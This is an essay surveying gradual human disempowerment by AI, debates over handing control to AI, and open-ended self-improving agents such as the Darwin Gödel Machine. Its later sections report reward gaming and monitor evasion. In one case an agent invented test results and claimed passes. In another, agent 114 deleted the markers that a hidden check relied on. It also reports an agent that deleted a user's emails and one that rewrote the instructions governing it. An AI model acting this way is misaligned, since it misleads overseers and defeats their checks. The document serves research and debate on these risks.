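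Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideologies that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear along with those communities. If AI systems produce and spread ideas, an ideology could do people much more harm and still survive.

People could lose their role in decisions without anyone intending it. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and competing states face the same pressure. Fixing one problem can also create another. If a state taxes AI profits to support citizens who no longer earn wages, it solves the problem of their income but leaves them reliant on a state that no longer depends on them. Elections could continue even as politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

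Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but direct less and less of what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to obtain food and other necessities. Suppose people direct 95% of an economy's spending and AI systems direct the other 5%. If the spending that people direct grows by 3% a year and the spending that AI systems direct grows by 20%, after twenty years people will spend 81% more but direct only 47% of the total. They might well not notice their shrinking share, because each of them would be richer than before.

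### Replies to the argument

The most detailed reply is *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which its author describes as very rough notes. The author accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some will still own capital. All income would go to these human owners unless AI systems earned wages, in which case governments could tax those wages and give the money to people. People with money would still decide which films, books and companions sell, even if AI systems made them all.

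The critic concludes that these pressures could take power from most people, but probably not from everyone. The heads of a few governments and AI companies would still be in charge, and their AI systems, if honest, would warn them before they lost control. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The critic still considers such concentration a serious risk.

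Much of the disagreement is about whether owning something is the same as directing it. In the example above, people might legally own all the money that AI systems spend. Someone who owns shares in a thousand companies and lets an AI system vote on their behalf has an income and a formal right to intervene. As with the councillor, their influence depends on whether they would notice a reason to use that right.

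The critic also asks why handing over decisions should be bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent. If an aligned AI would choose better, refusing to let it choose could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, treat the ability to direct resources towards chosen ends as part of humanity's potential, so they would count its loss as enormous even if nobody's standard of living fell.

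Another objection is that people can deal with a gradual problem as it appears, when they will understand it much better and have AI systems to help. That would be convincing if people only lacked information, but they have responded slowly to climate change despite decades of clear warnings. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring it first, for example by tracking the share of GDP that AI produces and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

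In the notes, the critic also tries to strengthen the argument. Suppose hundreds of companies sell AI products, and customers prefer ones that flatter them slightly and play down long-term risks. Honest products exist, but most people don't believe they are more honest. People who hand over more control get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify having done so. The critic found this version more convincing than expected, but it depends on AI systems being somewhat misaligned without seeking power. The critic doubts this would last, because people would have millions of AI systems working on alignment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence.

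### Disempowerment in real conversations

If customers do reward AI products for weakening their judgement, there should already be signs of it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for these signs in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the other two researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect users' privacy, the team had one Claude model discard irrelevant conversations and another rate the rest, then studied summaries of groups of similar conversations.

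By their definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The definition concerns what happens to the person rather than what they are able to do. For example, someone might ask an AI system to write a public comment on a building project, then submit the comment even though it misstates their view. They could still have written their own, so a measure of their options would show no loss, but they have been disempowered by this definition.

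The definition doesn't measure participation either. Sharma and colleagues state that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself, and neither is losing a skill such as navigating by the stars if one has GPS. A person who lets an AI system make every decision is therefore not disempowered if it decides as they would have. Kulveit and colleagues would still worry about a society of such people, because the society would no longer need them.

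A conversation rarely shows what a user truly values, so the researchers mainly rated the *potential* for disempowerment, from none to severe. They looked separately for signs that it had happened, such as expressions of regret.

| What may be distorted | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
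| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

In a service with 100 million conversations a day, even 0.076% is 76,000 conversations. The rates also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In some of the worst cases, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then came back and said "it wasn't me".

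The researchers checked whether users liked such conversations by analysing a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was well below average where there were signs that someone had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, probably because regret was one of the signs. Approval was still above average where someone had adopted a false belief. Most of these users went on believing it, so nobody could have detected the problem from their ratings.

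A company that trained its models to maximise approval might therefore make this problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores responses during training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the answer that the preference model scored highest. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the average answer. The scores did not favour disempowering answers as strongly as users' ratings would suggest, but they did little to filter them out.

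Among the rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed. The absolute rates are also rough, because although the rating model was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, the scale had only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" as agreement with "severe". The study also treated each conversation separately, so it would miss anyone who regretted a decision but never mentioned it to Claude.

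### Time to work out what to want

Sharma and colleagues suggest that people have to discover their values for themselves. Some researchers want AI to protect that process for humanity as a whole. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, has written that he would be happy if AI gave people "time/space/safety to figure out what they want" while acting to keep their options open. He wants people to choose when and how AI takes part in their moral deliberation, rather than be forced into it by the need to stay competitive. He thought AI could be a tool for that deliberation, but every proposal he had seen for AI to replace it seemed really bad to him.

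This is the forest planner's reasoning applied to a civilisation. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have called one version of it the long reflection, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good future would be. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) proposes a more general idea, "viatopia", a state from which society is likely to reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to education, which helps a teenager who has no idea what to do in life. He expects planned utopias to look abhorrent to later generations, as most past ones do now. He also thinks that solving problems one at a time won't be enough when superintelligence brings many huge ones at once.

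MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. Society should also keep a wide variety of futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and arrange its debates so that better arguments win over time. The long reflection is one possible viatopia, and he thinks it might not have to last long, because superintelligence could do so much thinking quickly. That speed would also make it easier for people to leave the reflection to AI.

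Under MacAskill's precise definition, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If that outcome scores 100, a society with a 60% chance of reaching it and a 40% chance of ending up with something worthless scores 60 and qualifies. If half of that 40% is instead a disaster worth −100, the society scores 40 and doesn't qualify. A society run by a well-meaning autocrat could qualify with the first set of odds, unless one believes, as the definition allows, that a future reached through dictatorship can't be among the best. The definition doesn't mention options, so keeping them open is worthwhile only as long as it improves the odds of a good future.

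David Mathers, commenting on the essay, asked why people who are bad at describing a utopia should be any better at describing a viatopia. He also noticed that the essay doesn't mention concentration of power or wealth, which he thought a society would probably need to avoid to reach a good future.

### Lock-in and paternalism

A long reflection is mainly meant to prevent value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that nobody can change it later. A powerful AI system could cause lock-in by enforcing its makers' values indefinitely. Building an AI system that only widened people's choices would not remove the need for a view of what is good, because some choices remove other people's choices, and somebody has to decide which of them to allow.

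Suppose every adult in a community votes to have AI systems raise all future children in one faith, with no way to leave. An AI system that refuses is paternalistically overriding the adults' choice, but one that obeys lets them choose for everyone born afterwards. An instruction to preserve choice doesn't resolve this conflict without a rule about whose choices count. The same conflict can arise within one person's life, when someone wants to take on a debt they will never be able to repay.

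A designer can at least try to build in as few values as possible. Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", which MacAskill mentions as one possible viatopia, has two main rules. Communities may pursue any ideal they like as long as members are free to leave, and no community may impose its ideal on another. Even these rules reflect values that the community in the example would reject. A right to leave is also of little use to children who have never heard of anywhere else, so protecting it might require schools that their parents do not want.

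### The price of keeping options open

Waiting to settle humanity's future has drawbacks. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of choosing well if it settles its future now and an 80% chance after a period of reflection. Suppose also that each year of waiting carries a 1% risk of a catastrophe that ends the process, and that settling the future removes this risk. Reflection is then worthwhile if it takes no more than 46 years. At a 5% annual risk, the limit is nine years. These figures leave out people who die of diseases that a faster society would have cured. Tristan Katz, another commenter on MacAskill's essay, argued that the transition to superintelligence carries immense risks, so the priority should be to delay that transition until people can make it safe.

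Someone also has to enforce the wait. Suppose 200 governments and companies could each take a step that permanently decides the future, such as building an AI system to impose their values, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one does so within ten years is 86%. An authority able to stop all of them would have to watch them closely and be more powerful than any of them. If it became corrupt or mistaken, it could cause the lock-in it was set up to prevent. MacAskill wants the institutions of a viatopia to be hard to overturn, which would also make a bad institution hard to remove.

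Keeping options open helps only if later decision-makers choose well. If reflection raises the chance of a good choice from 50% to just 55%, the longest worthwhile wait at a 1% annual risk falls from 46 years to nine. If reflection makes the choice worse, no wait is worthwhile. Wei Dai, who also commented on the essay, doubted that reflection would help much, because people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thought the vast majority of people lacked both the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values in a positive way, and that people often hold moral views to gain status and cannot admit it. He expected AI to make these problems worse or not improve them enough, and saw no solution without a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy. The ratings from Claude users also suggest that the people doing the reflecting may prefer AI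 systems that confirm what they already believe.

Letting a wiser AI choose for people could answer Wei Dai, but it would take away the participation that the reflection was supposed to protect.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about keeping people involved in decisions. In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had told an audience at Harvard that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. He said that people shared this view because they thought the outcome inevitable, not because they thought it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He urged the audience to reject it, and on 18 November OpenAI published his essay based on the lecture, *The Silent Consensus*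 (2026), as his personal view. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI lab who fits Ball's description. He expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently, which he did not prefer but thought better than everyone dying.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Mills attributed this account to people familiar with internal discussions. The employees' reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars, in that if statistics show a machine prevents more deaths than any person could, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical.

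Mills linked this view to earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to hand decisions to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward, perhaps based on human values. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that he had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

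Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month.

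Amodei replied the same day. Castro reported in Newsweek that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and insisted that AI remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question with old arguments for autocracy, saying that even if a central authority decided more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He said Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He favoured more automation of such tasks in many cases, but thought it might need to slow or stop where it threatened severe job losses or let AI develop its own successors without adequate supervision.

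Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). Axios stood by its original story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

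The stated positions of Amodei, Altman and Wang are closer than the headlines suggest. All three reject rule by AI, and their companies all sell systems that do more and more work without people. The distinction between governing and finishing a task answers the charge that Amodei wants AI to rule, but it doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that people could lose control through a long series of delegated tasks, each of them reasonable. For example, if an AI system researches and drafts a law, and legislators approve it because the system's earlier drafts were good, the system has finished a task and also taken part in governing.

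On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and that this is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Taken literally, the aim has the problem that Byrnes and Steiner found in Cannell's proposal, since an AI that maximises people's options has a reason to stop them from using any up. The proposed limit deals more directly with participation, because people are more likely to stay involved in decisions if machines are not far better at making them. But better decisions would give an advantage to any company or country that ignored the limit, so the limit would have to apply to all of them.

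## Open-ended learning

The proposals discussed so far protect something that people or machines already have, such as intact vases, spare options or a say in decisions. Researchers who study open-endedness want a system to keep producing things that did not exist before. They take biological evolution and science as examples, since neither has a final target. Rewarding a system for producing new things requires a test of what counts as new, and the simplest test is too easy, because a random-number generator can keep passing it by producing new numbers.

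### New to someone who can learn

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, proposed a stricter test that depends on an observer. A system produces a sequence of outputs, which might be papers, aircraft designs or ways of playing a game. The observer studies the first t of them and then tries to predict a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is on average. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

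novel: for every t and every T after t, there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

learnable: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T

Novelty means that an observer who stops studying will always meet something harder to predict later on. Learnability means that further study always helps.

Suppose every paper from a research lab uses all the ideas in the lab's earlier papers and adds one. A student who has read the first t papers will find T − t unfamiliar ideas in paper T. After 10 papers, the student would find 10 unfamiliar ideas in paper 20 and 40 in paper 50, so the lab's work is novel. Reading 5 more papers would cut the number in paper 20 to 5, so the work is also learnable. Hughes and colleagues also use a research lab as an example, and add that a student may ignore a paper's font but study its method closely. The observer's choice of what to predict determines what counts as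 interesting.

A television showing random noise fails the test because its pictures, though all different, do not become harder to predict on average. If someone keeps switching the television to a new and arbitrary kind of noise, the observer may be surprised every time. But the observer cannot use the earlier kinds of noise to predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

A fixed curriculum can seem open-ended for a while. Someone reading today's Wikipedia in a suitable order may find it open-ended until their memory is full. After that, they forget old articles as they read new ones, and a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule. A narrow subject such as elliptic-curve cryptography stops being open-ended sooner, when the reader has understood every article. By the same reasoning, Hughes and colleagues argue that a language model trained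 once on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for anyone able to model that dataset. They accept that the argument weakens if developers keep retraining the model on new data, or if the model recombines ideas while something outside it checks the results.

The test is demanding because a single paper from which the student learns nothing would break the second condition. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version in which further study only rarely makes predictions worse. They also allow a system to be open-ended for a limited time. One of their examples is AdA, an agent that learned from a pool of 25 billion simulated tasks. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training.

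Another of their examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Its successive strategies surprised experts, who improved by studying them. Someone who already knew perfect play would have found nothing new in them, and an average player would eventually have been unable to learn from them. AlphaGo's developers trained it to win, so a system can be open-ended in this sense while pursuing an ordinary finite goal. Rewarding novelty is only one way to try to build such a system.

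### Searching without a goal

The best-known experiment with such a reward is older than the definition. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, described novelty search, a form of simulated evolution that rewards a program only for behaving differently from those before it. They used it to evolve small neural networks that steer a robot through a maze:

1. Run the robot for a fixed time and record where it ends up.
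2. Score it by how far that place is from the k nearest places where other robots ended up. The comparison covers the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries.
3. If the score is above a threshold, add the robot to the archive.
4. Breed new robots from those with the highest scores, with small random changes, and start again.

The score is called sparseness:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

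where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest neighbours of x. In the maze, dist was the square of the distance between two end points. With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3 ≈ 4.7. One that stops 10, 11 and 12 units away scores about 122. Once many robots have ended up in the same corner, stopping there earns almost nothing.

For comparison, Lehman and Stanley ran the same evolutionary program with a reward for finishing close to the goal, and again with parents chosen at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal, with the average number of robots tested in brackets.

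| Maze | Rewarded for closeness | Rewarded for novelty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 (56,334) | 40 of 40 (18,274) | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 (35,109) | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not run |

Both mazes had dead ends near the goal. Suppose a dead end is 10 units from the goal, but the only open route first leads 50 units away from it. A robot rewarded for closeness scores higher in the dead end than anywhere on the first part of the route, so evolution keeps producing robots that drive into the dead end. Lehman and Stanley call such a reward deceptive. They compare it to a Chinese finger trap, which a person can escape only by first pushing their fingers further in. Under novelty search, robots stop earning reward for reaching the dead end after a few visits, but they earn it for reaching the start of the long route because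 no robot has been there yet. Robots on that route then become the parents of robots that get further along it.

The method still relied on what the researchers knew. They recorded where a robot ended up because the task was to reach a place. When they recorded only its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because it treated places on opposite sides of the goal as the same. Recording position more coarsely, by dividing the maze into 16 squares, did less harm. The search took about three times as long but still found the goal. Although the goal was not part of the reward, the researchers still checked every robot against it to know when to stop.

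*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* concludes that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its reward helps guide a search towards it. The maze results support this for problems with misleading dead ends. In the same study, novelty search evolved two-legged robots that walked significantly further than those evolved for distance. But in the maze with two walls removed, it did little better than the ordinary reward, because a robot could reach somewhere new just by wandering in a slightly different direction.

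### The screen of random noise

Those wandering robots were gaming the reward for novelty, and a curious agent can do the same without moving. Suppose an agent's reward is its surprise, in bits, at what it sees. An unexplored corridor might give 5 bits on the first visit and nothing once the agent knows what is there. A television that shows one of 256 pictures at random gives 8 bits at every step, so the agent will keep watching it. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. An empowerment maximiser would ignore the screen because its actions don't affect the pictures, but it can get stuck in front of a mirror, where its actions do change what it sees.

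One remedy, which Hughes and colleagues take from earlier work, is to subtract the surprise that comes from chance alone. An agent that has learned that the pictures are random expects 8 bits of surprise and gets 8, so it receives no reward. But chance is hard to tell from ignorance. A lecture in an unknown language sounds like noise to a beginner, and an agent that dismissed it as noise would never learn the language.

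Rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions avoids that mistake, since a beginner who listens long enough will start to predict the next word, while nobody gets better at predicting random pictures. But suppose the agent has a remote control that switches to a new kind of noise, and it takes a minute to learn how often each picture appears. The agent can then keep improving forever by changing channel every minute. Hughes and colleagues' definition excludes this case, because nothing learned on one channel helps with the next. A reward based on the definition would have to depend on whether today's learning helps with later outputs, which the agent cannot know until they arrive.

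### From difficulty to taste

Later systems tried to choose better challenges instead of rewarding surprise. Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley published one such program, POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), in 2019. As Hughes and colleagues describe it, POET keeps a population of agents and pairs each with a simulated terrain. It makes small random changes to the terrains and looks for challenging ones on which some agents do much better than others. It occasionally moves an agent to another terrain. Agents trained this way eventually crossed terrains that they could not learn to cross through direct training, because skills learned on one terrain helped them learn to cross another.

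POET's mutations make new terrains hard to predict, but each change is small, so a terrain closely resembles its ancestors. POET is therefore both novel and learnable for a person watching, but only until the agents can cross every terrain the program can describe.

Difficulty is also a poor guide to whether a task is interesting. A robot that has learned to lift a cup could practise lifting it one centimetre further to the left, then two, and never run out of new tasks it can learn. OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness, 2023) uses a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting and builds a curriculum from them. Because the model has learned from a great deal of human writing, it can rate washing up as a bigger step for the robot than another centimetre. A successor, OMNI-EPIC, also uses language models to write the tasks and their environments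 as code.

This solves the centimetre problem by bringing back a value judgement, much as designers of empowered robots had to decide which variables mattered. The judge has learned from what people have already written, so it may also reject a task that looks dull but later proves to be a stepping stone. In the hard maze, a judge that knew where the goal was might well have rejected the long route as uninteresting.

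### A program that rewrites itself

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out that systems like OMNI do not change their own method of improvement. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber imagined a program without this limit, the Gödel machine, which rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are almost never available in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test and added an archive like the one in novelty search.

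Their system starts with a single coding agent, a language model with software that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent reads the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code, leaving the language model unchanged. The system then tests this child on coding tasks, starting with ten and adding more if it does well. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

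An agent is more likely to become a parent if it has a high score and few children. In a simplified version of the rule, an agent's weight is its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has nine children has a weight of 5, and one that solves 30% and has no children has a weight of 30. The weaker agent is therefore six times as likely to be the next parent.

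After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best one. The new software also helped language models that had played no part in the SWE-bench run:

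| Language model | Original agent | Best agent from the SWE-bench run |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The best agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent gained less on SWE-bench, where it scored 24.5%.

Two versions of the system did worse. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon slowed. In the other, each new agent replaced its parent, so a bad change held back every agent after it. With the archive, the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent twice recovered from a version that scored below its parent. As in the maze, the useful route led through places that looked worse. But no part of the score rewards novelty. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a truly open-ended process would change the tasks as well as the agents.

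### A perfect score without a solution

The same paper describes an agent that gamed its test. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that powered the agents, sometimes wrote a command and its result as plain text without running anything. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI developed the system with university researchers, and the company's own account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, adds that the false record stayed in the agent's notes, so the agent later treated its changes as having passed.

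The researchers applied the system to this problem. Their software added markers to the record whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the model was imitating a tool. An agent could score up to 2 points, averaged over three tasks, by avoiding such imitations and using real tools throughout.

In a run of 150 rounds, agent 96 reduced the problem without cheating and scored 1.67. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two changes to the original code. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, so the model had none to imitate and the check found none, though the model could still make up results. The researchers had told the agents not to change the markers, and had hidden the checking code because agents cheated more often when they could see it. Agent 114 could still defeat the hidden check because it controlled the records that the check relied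 on.

The archive stored every change, so the researchers could read what agent 114 had done and find the cheat. But the archive would not have stopped the cheat from spreading. Parents are chosen partly by score, so agent 114 was more likely to be chosen than the agent that did not cheat. A bonus for novelty would not have helped either, because disabling the test was also new.

### Where the successors stand

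Some later systems mainly improve the search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges a parent by how well its descendants do, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes more use of the archive. Besides learning from a single failure, an agent can compare its own attempts at different tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with an attempt by an agent from another branch of the family tree. With the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the system raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the software around the model. The same software with DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9%.

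*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports scores of 56.7% for the Huxley system and 78.3% for the Mendel system on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The two used different language models, so the gap is not due to the search method alone. Scores this high also bring the fixed-curriculum problem closer, because a search that has solved more than nine tenths of a benchmark has little left to learn from it.

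In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the original system by letting agents rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. They tested it on predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and on writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table shows typical scores out of 1 on tasks the agents had not seen.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
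|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Improvement procedure fixed | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |

The scores of zero for paper decisions exaggerate the gain. The original agent failed because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of what the full system learned was how to format its answers correctly. A hand-designed reviewer program scored 0.630.

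There is better evidence that the system learned how to improve. The researchers applied its improvement procedure to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds it produced a grader that scored about 0.62, while the original procedure typically made no progress. But the advantage shrank with time. When the agents could keep rewriting everything for 200 rounds, those with a head start reached 0.640 and those without reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

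In the main experiments, the language model, the tasks, the scoring and the method for choosing parents stayed fixed. The researchers state that their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. They kept some of these parts fixed partly for safety, since an agent that could rewrite its own scoring could get a perfect score more easily than agent 114 did. Other researchers are working on the tests. One system, AIDE², keeps a change to its own code only after a hidden evaluation. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) cites another system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the agents and their evaluators evolve together.

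### Necessary, and hard to check

Hughes and colleagues believe that artificial superhuman intelligence will have to be open-ended. They define such a system as one that outperforms every person at a wide range of tasks, so it must discover things that people do not know. They doubt that anyone could collect the necessary data beforehand, because people rarely record how they make discoveries, including the wrong turns. A system would have to make guesses, test them and build on the results, as scientists do. They add that people will need new discoveries to manage the risks of such powerful systems.

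The argument for discovery is persuasive, but it does not show that a system needs a reward for novelty. AlphaGo made discoveries by trying to win, and a system whose only objective was to cure a disease would also have to learn things nobody knew. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues also expected progress from larger models trained on passively collected data to level off soon. Models have improved greatly since then, partly by learning from their own attempts at tasks, which is closer to what Hughes and colleagues recommended than to training on a fixed dataset.

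Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) base a warning on the same definition in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. If a system is novel, it will always go on to produce outputs that an observer today would find harder to predict. A safety test today therefore cannot show that everything the system will produce is safe. An output judged acceptable now may be followed by one that is not, such as a discovery that makes it easier to build a biological weapon.

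An unpredictable system is not necessarily dangerous, and under the definition, an observer who keeps studying the system keeps getting better at predicting it, which partly addresses the concern. Much then depends on whether the observer can keep up with the system's output. Suppose the research lab from the earlier example publishes 20 papers a day and a safety reviewer can read five. After 100 days, the latest paper contains 1,500 ideas that the reviewer has never seen. At five papers a day, the reviewer would never fall behind, and the lab could still reach the same ideas eventually.

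Sheth and colleagues make a stronger claim, that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle" in which improving any two must make the third worse. They do not prove this, and the example suggests that the trade-off depends on how much the reviewer can read. If tools let the reviewer read 20 papers a day, the lab could work at full speed without outpacing the reviewer.

They also acknowledge that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely used, so their examples come from ordinary agents. One agent running on the software OpenClaw deleted a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first. Another OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed the effects for two weeks. The second case is more relevant because the agent was changing the instructions meant to control it, which a test done before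 the job's first run would have missed.

Their suggested remedies include limiting how much each output may differ from the last, testing the system continuously, and training overseers that evolve with it. They also propose keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, citing reachability measures like those of Krakovna and colleagues. This could exclude the stepping stones that make open-ended search useful, just as rewarding closeness to the goal kept robots from taking the long route through the maze. Penalising only irreversible steps would leave more room for exploration, since a search can move far from its starting point and still be able to return.

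Some researchers reply that open-ended methods improve safety by finding unusual inputs that make other models fail. Sheth and colleagues accept this but note that the same inventiveness can produce failures nobody has tested for. Others think that groups of agents may learn to cooperate without being forced to, but Sheth and colleagues answer that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a system that keeps changing. Others think that heavy restrictions would deprive society of valuable discoveries. Sheth and colleagues reply that they do not want to restrict development broadly and are mainly concerned about unconstrained use where failures could be severe or irreversible. This is a narrower demand than their call to deal with the risks before further development.

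### Whose game continues

Hughes and colleagues want any open-ended system that people build to "bring human observers along with it". If its outputs become too complex for people to understand, it is no longer learnable for them, and so by definition no longer open-ended for them. This gives a designer who chooses humans as the observers a reason to keep the system understandable.

But the definition works with any observer, including another machine or a part of the system itself. Two AI systems that write mathematical papers for each other could keep meeting both conditions after everyone had stopped reading the papers. Even with human observers, the definition requires only that people can follow what the system produces. An AI system could make every discovery itself and release the discoveries only as fast as people can study them. People would keep learning but would no longer take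 part in the research.

Novelty depends on what people already know, and interest depends on what they care about, so a system could also influence the observer. If it is rewarded for holding people's interest, changing their tastes might be easier than discovering anything. Sheth and colleagues warn of a similar feedback loop, in which people's preferences adapt to what the machines produce.

Carse's infinite players change the rules to keep one another in the game. A reward for novelty favours any new rule, whether it brings people in or shuts them out. Evolution, the field's main example of an open-ended process, has kept producing new forms of life for billions of years, but nearly all species have died out.

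The Darwin Gödel Machine can test a change and add the new agent to its archive without a person's approval. Zhang and colleagues leave open how people should stay involved as such systems grow more powerful, and ask whether human oversight should be part of what the system optimises. That would need a separate term in the objective, which the system could game by asking for approval when it doesn't need it.

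## What happens when others play to win

The thief in the first section could take every parcel because the robot's objective counted only working hours. A partner in ordinary bargaining can exploit the same weakness. Suppose two parties divide 100 every round, and the arrangement lasts only as long as both accept the split. Party A earns a reward of 1 for each round the arrangement continues. With a discount factor of 0.9, continuing forever is worth 10 to A whatever its share, and a breakdown is worth 0. So when Party B threatens to quit unless it gets all 100, A accepts.

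B would lose income by quitting, so the threat may well be a bluff, but that doesn't change A's choice. If there is one chance in a thousand that B means it, refusing lowers A's expected score by 0.01 and gains A nothing, because its objective doesn't count money.

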